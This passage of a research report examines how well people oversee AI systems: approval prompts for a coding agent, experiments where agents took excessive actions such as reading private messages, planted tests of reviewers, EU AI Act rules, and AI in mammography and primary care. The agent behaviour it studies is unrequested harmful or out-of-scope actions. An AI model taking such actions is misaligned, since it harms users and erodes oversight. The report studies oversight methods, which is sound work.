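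Among flagged sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a harmful action that scored at least 7 and that the user had not explicitly requested. The figure was 2.4% among sessions in auto mode, where an automated check decides which actions may run. Sessions with manual approval had the higher rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These data come from people doing their own work, with real consequences, which the planted-command study lacked. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and the safety systems may flag harmless sessions more often in one mode than in the other. Suppose the two modes are equally safe, and each has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contain serious harm that the systems flag. If the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions, 6.3% of those contain serious harm. If they flag 2,625 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because these run longer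 and contain more actions that look suspicious, the share is 2.4%. A difference in flagging could also hide a larger advantage for auto mode, so the comparison needs the total number of sessions in each mode and the share flagged.

Users also chose their own mode, since Anthropic made auto mode the default only in August. People who work on live systems may prefer to approve each action, and Anthropic still advises them to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Those who do so add riskier work to the manual group. Suppose serious harm occurs in 8% of flagged sessions that touch a live system and 1% of the others, in either mode. The rate would be about 6.3% for manual sessions if 76% of them touched live systems, and 2.4% for auto-mode sessions if 20% did. Because that difference in work is so large, selection seems more likely to explain part of the gap than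 all of it.

Errors by the model that graded the sessions could make the measured gap larger or smaller than the true one. If the model wrongly found serious harm in 2% of harmless sessions in both groups, the true rates would be about 4.4% and 0.4%, a larger relative difference than the one measured. But the grader may have treated the modes differently. For example, it had to judge how explicitly users had asked for an action, and it may or may not have counted clicking "approve" as asking. Anthropic reports no check of these grades against human judgement.

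It also doesn't give the number of sessions. Five harmful sessions out of 79 and two out of 83 would produce the same percentages, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The data come only from accounts that agree to share them, so the result may not apply to companies that refuse, which may have stricter rules about what an agent can access.

Even a fair comparison of the modes would not show how many dangerous requests people catch. The 6.3% doesn't include requests that users correctly refused in sessions with no other harm. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it excluded actions that ran without a prompt because of a user's own rules. If someone had allowed every Python command months earlier, a harmful script could run in a "manual" session without anyone looking at it first.

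Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and it announced these results to explain why it was changing the default. That doesn't make the figures wrong, and Anthropic used an outside vendor for the planted-command study. But Anthropic decided which comparisons to run and which details to publish. It did not publish some details that could weaken its case, such as the number of flagged sessions and the timing of the planted command.

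### Two experiments on permission decisions

Two smaller experiments from 2026 report refusals of both good and bad requests, so they can be used to calculate sensitivity. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 113 Americans who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other 7 went beyond those tasks and included reading private messages and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

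In one group, 34 people approved or denied every action. In another, a model allowed eight actions automatically and passed the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to 44 participants. Another 35 participants wrote rules in advance, each set to "allow", "ask" or "never", for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

The people who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. For those who wrote rules, the share of excessive actions blocked was about 20 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which sent most decisions back to them during the day. They then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about.

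Yan first assigned participants at random, but later recruited some only for the group that wrote rules, because that group was too small. This could have biased the comparison, but the difference was slightly larger, at 25 points, in the original random sample. It is less clear why people with rules approved more. They saw prompts only for actions their rules didn't settle, so their 67% approval rate covers a different set of decisions from the 40% rate among people who were asked about every action.

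Detection rates also depend heavily on what the researchers plant. Among people who reviewed every action, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Planting only the phone call would have given a detection rate of 12%, and planting only the announcement would have given 79%. Some participants may also have welcomed the phone call. Yan counts any action the task didn't require as excessive, which is a much looser standard than Anthropic's "clearly dangerous".

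Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied harm that a single prompt doesn't reveal. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and only the earlier steps show that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

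The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four displays. The first gave a short description of the agent's action. The second added the action's exact details, and the third added the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log, but organised them into a statement of the action's consequences. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about malicious requests.

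Approval of malicious requests fell from 55.0% with the simplest display to 24.2% with the organised one. Approval of harmless requests also fell, from 91.7% to 85.8%, so some of the improvement could have come from people refusing more requests overall. The sensitivity index rose from about 1.3 to 1.8, which suggests people were also better at telling the two apart. Most of the gain came from supplying more information. Organising it lowered unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the interval ranges from a 19.7-point fall to a 3.8-point rise.

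| Study and method | People | Requests to refuse | Bad requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding agent's prompts | 1,053 | 1 per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan, approving every action | 34 | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, simplest display | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, organised display | 20 | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | 14.2% |

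People refused a much larger share of the bad requests in the two small experiments, where such requests were common, than in Anthropic's study, where each session had one. That fits the idea that people stop looking when there is rarely anything to find, which Hossain and colleagues warn would be the main risk in real use. But the studies also differ in their participants, tasks and definitions of a bad request, so the comparison can't show that rarity caused the difference. An experiment could test this by giving some people one malicious request in 12 and others one in 200.

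Yan's figures also show what happens to an approval rate when only the mix of requests changes. The people who decided on every action approved about 73% of them. If they kept the same habits but only one request in 1,000 was excessive, their refusal rate would be

> 0.001 × 59.6% + 0.999 × 5.9% ≈ 6%

Their approval rate would then be 94%, close to the figures for Claude Code, even though they would still catch most of the excessive actions.

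Better displays take more time to use. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with the simplest display and 33.2 seconds with the organised one. Anthropic says developers may face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. At 100 prompts, the organised display would take about 55 minutes instead of 27, and people with deadlines would probably not keep reading that carefully.

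### Logs and overseers in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires both logs and human overseers, but only for high-risk systems, so most use of coding agents probably falls outside these requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* text, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, to help identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Its *Article 14* text requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. Under its *Article 26* text, organisations that use such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the logs for at least six months. Amendments that appeared on EUR-Lex in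 July 2026 apply all three articles from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. A log can show that the system recorded events, that the organisation kept the records, and that someone overrode or stopped the system on a given day. For remote biometric identification, it must also identify the people who verified a match. But it can't show whether overseers looked properly, understood the system or would have noticed a mistake. Gan and Gan also point out that the Act doesn't specify how to maintain overseers' competence once AI does the routine work.

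### Planted tests in live use

Organisations could test whether people notice mistakes by planting errors in their ordinary work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking how long reviewers spend on each request, how often they override the system and how many planted errors they catch. Logs already contain the times and the overrides, but a short time does not necessarily mean a careless review. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers decided faster with the organised display than with the log, but also approved fewer malicious requests.

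Other industries already run such tests. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American airport security agency projects images of weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds. American clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator already knows alongside real patients' samples. At AI companies, automated monitors flag actions by internal agents, and people review some of the flagged actions. Researchers have planted failures to test the monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the reviewers.

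A planted test in Claude Code could work as it did in Anthropic's study, where the screen showed a false command and approving it did nothing dangerous. Users would be working on their own code, under their own deadlines, and seeing the usual number of harmless prompts. If the software chose the moment at random, researchers could see whether the same kinds of user become less careful over a long session. They could also use the formula to estimate f from the measured value of s and an assumed value of d.

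The tests would have to be rare, or people would start looking for them. If one prompt in 1,000 contained a planted command, a user who answers 100 prompts a day would see one every ten working days. Gan and Gan calculate that even 100 errors and 100 harmless cases leave a standard error of about 0.25 on the sensitivity index in their example. One user would take about four years to see 100 planted commands, but a company with 200 such users would reach that number in a week. The tests could therefore measure how well a company's staff detect errors as a group, but not how well any one person does.

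Tests with planted commands would also cover only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. A company whose staff catch every planted command to delete a database might still not know whether they would notice one that sends a password to an outside server. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests plausibly overstate detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

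Planted commands could considerably reduce users' trust in permission prompts, which are supposed to show what will happen if they say yes. A planted prompt is deliberately false. If planted commands were as common as real dangerous ones, half of the alarming prompts would be tests, and a user who knew this might approve a real one. Someone who refused a planted command might also stop work to investigate a break-in that never happened. The software could prevent this by revealing the test as soon as the user answered, but that would probably make the user more alert for a while. Researchers could measure this effect by varying how often different users get a test.

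Consent is also a problem. Anthropic's testers had agreed to take part in a study, even if they didn't know what it was measuring, but a paying customer has agreed only to use a coding tool. A company could ask users in advance for permission to run occasional unannounced tests. But users who agreed might be more careful than those who declined, which would bring back the selection problem that live tests were meant to avoid. Employers could instead require the tests for all staff, as airports do, but staff might then fear that missing a command would count against them. Reporting results only for whole teams would reduce that fear and lose little information, since each person would see too few planted commands for an individual score to mean much.

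## AI-supported breast screening in a trial and in routine use

Mistakes are easier to identify in breast screening than in a log of approved commands, which rarely shows which approvals were wrong. If a radiologist clears the mammogram (breast X-ray) of a woman who has cancer, a doctor will often diagnose the cancer within a few years, and researchers can go back to see who missed it. Two large studies, a randomised trial in Sweden and an observational study in Germany, followed radiologists who read mammograms with AI.

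In both countries, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Doubtful cases are discussed at a consensus meeting, where it is decided whether to recall the woman for further tests, such as ultrasound or a biopsy. A recall that finds no cancer is a false positive. An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that is diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last one.

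### The Swedish trial

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. Only 172 women, 0.2% of those who came for screening, declined to take part, according to Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. The trial therefore hardly had the refusal problem that METR faced.

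An AI system called Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they first read the images unaided and then turned on marks showing where the software had found something suspicious. The same 16 radiologists worked in both groups. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read, so those who liked AI could not choose to work with it (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*).

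Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 in the other group (5.0 per 1,000), a 29% higher rate with AI. False positives were nearly equal, at 772 and 765. Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings with AI, 61,248 compared with 109,692.

Lång and colleagues did not measure the time saved, but estimated that one radiologist would need 4.6 months less to read the AI group's mammograms for the first 80,000 women, assuming 50 examinations an hour. The mammograms read by one radiologist instead of two were the less suspicious ones, which are probably quicker to read, so the saving in hours may well be less than 44%.

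The trial tested the score, the marks and the smaller number of readers together. To separate their effects, Lång's team is now running the same software on the control group's images, as Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. Mammograms with a score of 10 had two readers in both groups, and because assignment was random, they should contain cancer about equally often. If radiologists who saw the score and marks found more cancers in these mammograms, the AI's information was probably the reason.

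### Sensitivity and interval cancers

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's main outcome, the interval cancer rate, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which is 12% lower (95% confidence interval: 35% lower to 18% higher). MASAI's organisers designed the trial to show that AI-supported screening, with far fewer readings, would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and the result narrowly met that criterion. The reduction could easily be due to chance, although ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents it as an established effect.

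Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found. In the counts behind the published rates, which ecancer gives, there were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other:

> with AI: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%
>
> without AI: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

This difference in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but most of it comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Even if AI had prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would have risen to 338 / (338 + 93) = 78.4%, a rise about two thirds as large as the one observed.

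The AI group also had more known cancers in total, 420 against 355. Two random groups of this size should have about the same number of cancers, and a gap of 65 is larger than chance would usually produce. Without AI, some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found after the two years of follow-up, for example at the next screening. Others might never have caused illness, and finding those is overdiagnosis, which leads to treatment with no benefit.

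Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive in situ cancers (those that have not spread into surrounding tissue), with three in each group, which is some evidence against widespread overdiagnosis. However, the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 without AI to 100 with it. The next screening round should help distinguish overdiagnosis from earlier detection, because if AI mainly found cancers earlier, the AI group should then have fewer left to find. Lång's team plans to study this.

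### Choosing a viewer in Germany

In the German study, PRAIM, radiologists decided when to use AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed the screening of 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 sites. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the AI software, Vara MG. The software assessed every mammogram, but radiologists got its full support only if they used its viewer instead of their usual one, which they could choose to do for each examination. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two readers submitted a report through the AI viewer.

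The software tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal, and radiologists could see this tag in their worklist before choosing a viewer. Some read the normal examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, because the AI viewer could not at first enlarge all four images together and consensus meetings ran more smoothly when everyone had made their notes in the same program. As a result, 59.4% of examinations in the AI group had the normal tag, compared with 53.3% in the control group.

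This habit makes AI look worse at finding cancer. Suppose AI has no effect, and radiologists find cancer in 0.2 of every 1,000 examinations with the normal tag and 15 of every 1,000 others. The detection rates per 1,000 would be

> AI group: 0.594 × 0.2 + 0.406 × 15 ≈ 6.2
>
> control group: 0.533 × 0.2 + 0.467 × 15 ≈ 7.1

The AI group would appear to find 13% fewer cancers purely because of the selection effect that also arises when programmers choose which tasks to give an AI assistant. Eisemann and colleagues learned of the habit from feedback sessions with the radiologists and replaced their original analysis plan because of it.

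Their new method was overlap weighting. They estimated each examination's propensity score, e, which is the probability that someone would read it with the AI viewer, given its tag and its radiologists. Each examination in the AI group gets weight 1 − e, and each one in the control group gets weight e. Suppose a pair of radiologists uses AI for 800 of 1,000 normal-tagged examinations and 400 of 1,000 others. After weighting, the normal-tagged ones count as 800 × 0.2 = 160 in the AI group and 200 × 0.8 = 160 in the control group. The others count as 400 × 0.6 = 240 and 600 × 0.4 = 240, so both groups have the same mix of normal-tagged and other examinations. Radiologists who nearly always chose the same viewer contribute very little, so the result mainly describes those who used both.

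| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unweighted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found, weighted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% |
| Recalls, unweighted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls, weighted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

The confidence interval for the weighted difference in cancers found runs from 5.7% to 30.8%. The interval for recalls runs from 6.5% fewer to 1.7% more.

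Weighting completely changed the result for recalls, and the normal tag does not explain why. If we adjust the published counts for the tag alone, the AI group finds 23% more cancers but also recalls 28% more women. The finding that AI did not increase recalls therefore depends on adjusting for who read the images. That adjustment is reasonable because radiologists differ in how readily they recall women, and those who used AI most may have recalled the most women anyway. Adjusting for each radiologist individually, instead of for each combination of readers, gave much the same result.

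A yes-or-no tag is still a crude measure of how suspicious an image looks. Before weighting, the software rated 3.7% of examinations without the normal tag as highly suspicious in the AI group, compared with 3.3% in the control group. The AI group may therefore have had slightly more cancers to find, though the adjustment for readers could have removed this difference.

Eisemann and colleagues also ran a placebo test, which gave an estimated difference in detection of only 0.8%. They conclude that no confounding remained. The test suggests that their method can handle the reading habit they knew about, but it is weaker evidence about habits that nobody mentioned in the feedback sessions.

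### Alerts with an outcome attached

The AI viewer has a second feature, which Vara calls the safety net. If a radiologist judges a mammogram unsuspicious but the software rates it highly suspicious, the viewer shows an alert, marks the region and prompts the radiologist to reconsider. The log therefore records the radiologist's first judgement, the alert and the radiologist's final response. For some women, these records can also be linked to a diagnosis.

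The software rated 3,959 examinations in the AI group as highly suspicious and showed an alert for 2,233 of them. Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts, or 48%. These led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all cancers found in the AI group.

Screening would probably have found some of these 204 cancers without the AI alerts. In more than half of the AI group's examinations, only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer, and the other might have noticed the cancer on their own. The alerts therefore added at most 204 detections, although Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers.

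Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and it is unclear how often they were right. Women they recall get further imaging and, if necessary, a biopsy, but women whose alerts they reject usually get neither unless the second radiologist raises a concern. The study followed women for at least 200 days to allow time for the paperwork on diagnoses after a recall, but many missed cancers would take longer to appear.

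Any estimate of how well radiologists used the alerts depends heavily on the missing outcomes. If 1% of the women with rejected alerts had cancer, radiologists missed about 12 cancers and caught 204, or 94%. If cancer was as common among these women as among those with accepted alerts (19%), radiologists missed about 220 and caught 48%. Both figures ignore the 536 accepted alerts that did not lead to a recall. The acceptance rate here has the same weakness as an approval rate for an agent's commands, except that later diagnoses can supply the missing outcomes.

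If researchers count every woman who had no further tests as free of cancer, screening will appear to have found every cancer, however many it missed.

MASAI's radiologists also often overruled the AI. Their instructions were to recall women with the highest 1% of risk scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. Of the first 490 such women, they recalled 189, of whom 136 had cancer. The high share of cancers among the recalled women doesn't show how many of the other 301 had cancer.

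Radiologists may be too willing to dismiss AI warnings. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes consensus decisions in ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study. Radiologists recalled 4.6% of women whom only the AI had flagged, and 22% of those recalled had cancer. They recalled 14.2% of women whom only one radiologist had flagged, and 3.4% of those recalled had cancer. For every 1,000 women flagged, this amounts to about 10 cancers from 46 recalls when only the AI flagged them, and about 5 from 142 when only one radiologist did. This suggests that recalling more of the women flagged by AI would have found more cancers, unless radiologists had already recalled nearly all of those who had cancer. Only follow-up of the women who weren't recalled can show whether they had.

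Radiologists could also trust reassuring labels too much. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women despite a normal tag and found 20 cancers, or 1.3 per 10,000 normal-tagged examinations. In the control group, the rate was 2.3 per 10,000. Perhaps radiologists using the AI viewer looked less carefully at normal-tagged images. They spent a median of 16 seconds on them, compared with 30 seconds on images with neither a tag nor an alert. But the control group's rate is based on only 25 cancers, neither rate is weighted, and radiologists in the control group could also have seen the tag in their worklist.

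### What both the radiologist and the AI missed

When a radiologist rejects an AI alert, the log records the disagreement, but when both classify a mammogram as normal, the log contains nothing to investigate. A hospital could recall every woman whose alert a radiologist had rejected and still not know how many cancers the radiologist and the AI had both missed.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026), a Norwegian study, tested the version of Transpara used in MASAI. The software gave its highest score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening but only 45.0% of interval cancers, so checking only the highest-scoring images would have missed more than half of the interval cancers. A raised score also doesn't always mean that the software has found the tumour. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial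 intelligence tool* (2026), which studied women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips, 10 of 18 interval cancers had an intermediate or high score, but the AI marked the right place in only three.

Interval cancers are useful because they are found through symptoms or later tests, whatever the radiologist and the AI decided. Not all of them are screening mistakes. Lång and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 20–30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. The others may have been hard to see, or may have grown since. In a randomised trial, new tumours should be about equally common in both groups, so a large enough difference in interval cancers would show that one screening method had missed more. PRAIM was not randomised, so its follow-up will have to rely on weighting again.

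The length of follow-up also affects measured sensitivity. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) followed women in the British health service for 39 months and reported a sensitivity of 43.7% for the first reader and 54.1% for Google's AI. In MASAI, sensitivity without AI was 73.8%. This is partly because MASAI had two readers, but longer follow-up also gives more cancers time to appear and count as missed, so sensitivities from studies with different follow-up periods are not directly comparable.

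Interval cancers are also rare, so even a trial of 106,000 women had only 175 of them. If AI reduces them by 12%, a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. Few organisations could run a trial that large, but a national screening programme could collect records on a million women as part of its normal work.

### Whether the two studies agree

The studies differ in almost everything except the task.

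| | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 105,915, aged 40–80 | 461,818, aged 50–69 |
| Radiologists | 16 at one unit | 119 at 12 sites |
| AI system | Transpara | Vara MG |
| Who decided on AI use | Random assignment | The radiologists |
| Readers with AI | One for most women, two for high risk | Two |
| Change in cancers found | +29% (9% to 51%) | +17.6% (5.7% to 30.8%) |
| Recalls per 1,000, without and with AI | 19 and 21 | 38 and 37 |
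| Interval cancers | 12% fewer, not significant | Left to later follow-up |

In both the trial and routine use, radiologists found more cancers with AI, and recalls did not rise by a statistically significant amount. The ranges for cancers found overlap widely. Encouragingly, this result appears with two AI systems and in two countries, one of which recalls twice as many women as the other.

MASAI and PRAIM tested different uses of AI. MASAI shows that one radiologist with AI can replace two for most women without a large loss. PRAIM kept two radiologists throughout, so it tested AI as an addition. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer readings and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. That detection figure leaves out the 20 cancers that radiologists found in the AI group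 despite a normal tag, since nobody would have read those images. The calculation doesn't account for any cancers that both the radiologists and the software missed.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a systematic review, pooled MASAI with two other prospective studies and found a 13% increase in detection, with an interval from 17% lower to 55% higher. The review advises against using that figure because the studies addressed different questions.

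For the same reason, MASAI can't confirm that PRAIM's weighting removed the bias. LaLonde's experiment could test other estimates because they were of the same programme's effect, but MASAI's result would be the same whether the true effect of Vara's software were 5% or 30%. The German sites could test the weighting directly by randomly assigning the viewer for some examinations and hiding the normal tag until the radiologist had opened the images. They could then compare the measured effect with the weighted estimate for the same radiologists.

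## A randomised test of a clinical assistant inside working clinics

A cancer missed in breast screening often becomes apparent within a few years. Treatment errors in primary care are rarely as easy to identify, because most patients with a cough or a fever recover whether or not the clinician chose the right treatment. To find out whether an AI assistant helps in primary care, researchers must either count bad outcomes, which are rare, or ask experts to judge the quality of each visit.

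In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) relied mainly on expert judgement. They studied AI Consult, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o by Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship but no medical degree. Whenever a clinical officer finishes part of a patient's electronic record, such as the diagnosis, AI Consult reviews it and returns a colour. Green means no concern, yellow means there is advice the clinician can open or ignore, and red opens a warning the clinician must acknowledge before changing or keeping the plan.

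### Assigning clinicians instead of visits

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study covers almost 40,000 visits to 57 clinicians with the assistant and 49 without it. It leaves out the few patients who saw clinicians from both groups.

Penda could have randomised visits, as METR randomised developers' tasks, so that each clinician worked both with and without the assistant. But clinicians may learn from the alerts and apply the lessons to visits without them. The study found some sign of this. Among clinicians with the assistant, the share of visits in which the first check of any part of the record came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% among the others.

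The drawback of assigning clinicians is that visits to the same clinician tend to resemble one another, so each extra visit adds less information. If n is the total number of visits, m the number per clinician and ρ the correlation between visits to the same clinician, then

> effective number of visits = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Outside physicians rated 5,666 visits, or about 53 per clinician. If ρ were 0.05, these would carry as much information as about 1,600 independent visits. The study's main confidence intervals are not adjusted for this. A second analysis that made the adjustment found similar reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors, and both remained statistically significant.

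Clinicians in the same clinic also influence one another. One reported that better notes among AI users had "a ripple effect on non users of AI". If the assistant cut a clinician's error rate from 40% to 30%, and colleagues without it learned enough from AI users to lower theirs to 37%, the study would measure a gap of 7 points instead of 10.

The influence could also make the assistant look better than it is. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without, so clinicians without it may have had to take more of the waiting patients and work faster. Assigning whole clinics would mostly avoid both problems, but 15 clinics are very few to randomise, and their error rates varied a good deal.

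### Rated errors and patients' recovery

OpenAI recruited the 108 physicians who rated the visits, 29 of them from Kenya. They read each record without knowing which group it came from or that the study was about an AI tool. They scored four aspects of the visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The table shows the results for March and April, after clinicians had a month to get used to the assistant. Its error rates were calculated from the relative reductions and the numbers of visits per avoided error that Korom and colleagues report.

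| Type of error | Without AI | With AI | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Tests ordered | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

The physicians often disagreed. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained a treatment error had a kappa of 0.22. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

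> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With errors in about half of visits, two physicians would agree about 50% of the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.22 means these physicians agreed on roughly 61% of visits. This low agreement doesn't by itself undermine the result. If each physician misjudged about a quarter of visits at random, they would agree about this often, and the measured gap between the groups would be about half the true one. Errors that differ between the groups would be a bigger problem, for example if physicians gave higher scores to longer notes and one group's notes were longer.

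The patients' own reports showed no clear difference. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those treated with AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others (p = 0.23). Only about 39% of patients answered the call, and the study was too small to detect a difference of half a percentage point.

Patients' behavior is also a doubtful measure of good treatment. Patients who had received medicines that the physicians judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had not (7.9% against 12.3%). They may have been pleased to get the medicine they wanted.

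### Better care or better notes

A physician who rates care from the record can't tell whether the clinician skipped a question or asked it and didn't write down the answer. Suppose a clinical officer always asks about allergies but records the answer only when AI Consult prompts her. Her rating will improve with the assistant, although her patients get the same care.

Some of the improvement at Penda probably came about this way. The largest reduction was in errors of history and examination, which depend most on what the clinician writes down. By the end of the study, the median note was 600 characters long with AI Consult and 490 without. Treatment errors fell by 13% in the physicians' ratings and by 19% to 22% in ratings by OpenAI's own models. Korom and colleagues suggest that Goodhart's law may explain the difference, because clinicians had been writing notes for a language model to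 check.

On the other hand, clinicians with AI Consult also prescribed the wrong medicines less often, according to the physicians. A prescription is closer to care than a note is. But an antibiotic can look unjustified if the note omits the symptoms that called for it, so even this result depends partly on documentation.

A second trial at Penda made patients' health its main outcome. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics and followed 9,691 patients from April to July 2025. They counted a treatment failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Experts decided which events qualified without knowing which group each patient was in.

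Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's. If failures were more common there, the AI group could have a higher failure rate overall even if the assistant reduced failures in every clinic.

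The trial could not reliably detect a drop in failures smaller than a halving, from 2% to 1%. Its result makes a large benefit unlikely but is compatible with a modest one. The trial may also have understated the effect. It began four days after the first study ended, so unless clinicians stayed in their old groups, about half of the control group had just spent eleven weeks working with AI Consult and may have kept what they learned.

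Some benefits would also be hard to detect within 14 days. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer credits AI Consult with helping her find an infant's heart defect. Missing it might not have caused a treatment failure for months. A single case can't show whether she would have found the defect without the tool, but a few such cases could matter more than slightly better treatment for many coughs.

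Reviewers in the trial again preferred the records of clinicians with AI Consult. The odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for both diagnosis and treatment plan. But there was no significant difference in whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly or in how they managed high blood pressure. The interval for correct antibiotic use was very wide, so this is only weak evidence that prescribing stayed the same despite the better ratings.

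The most direct test comes from two clinics in Nigeria. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, had community health workers examine a patient and write a care plan, then revise it after feedback from a language model. A clinic physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both plans without knowing which was which. Academic physicians rated some of the plans from the written notes alone.

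The academics preferred the revised plans. The physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement, even though the health workers had changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. The feedback led health workers to drop some laboratory tests for malaria that would have been negative, but also to add negative tests for anaemia and urinary tract infections. It did not significantly increase the number of cases of these three conditions that they would have detected.

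This suggests that ratings of written records can overstate an assistant's value, though it doesn't show that this happened at Penda. The Nigerian health workers were trained mainly for basic and preventive care, and said they would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician. They also knew that someone else would make the real decisions. The physicians on site may have been wrong about some cases, but they knew things about the patients that weren't in the notes.

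All three studies found better-rated records, and none established that patients did better.

### Alerts left in red

Penda's managers tracked use of the assistant with the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which at least one part of the record was still red at its last check. If a clinician changes a prescription after a red alert, AI Consult checks the record again and will probably return yellow or green. If the clinician acknowledges the alert but changes nothing, the visit counts as left in red.

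Unlike most log measures, this one had a comparison group. AI Consult also ran for the clinicians without access, in a "shadow mode" that recorded its responses without showing them. Penda could therefore see how often visits would have ended in red without the alerts.

At first, the alerts made little difference. Both groups left 35–40% of visits in red. Penda then appointed respected colleagues to promote the assistant, coached clinicians individually, and told each one how their rate of visits left in red ranked among their peers. That rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other.

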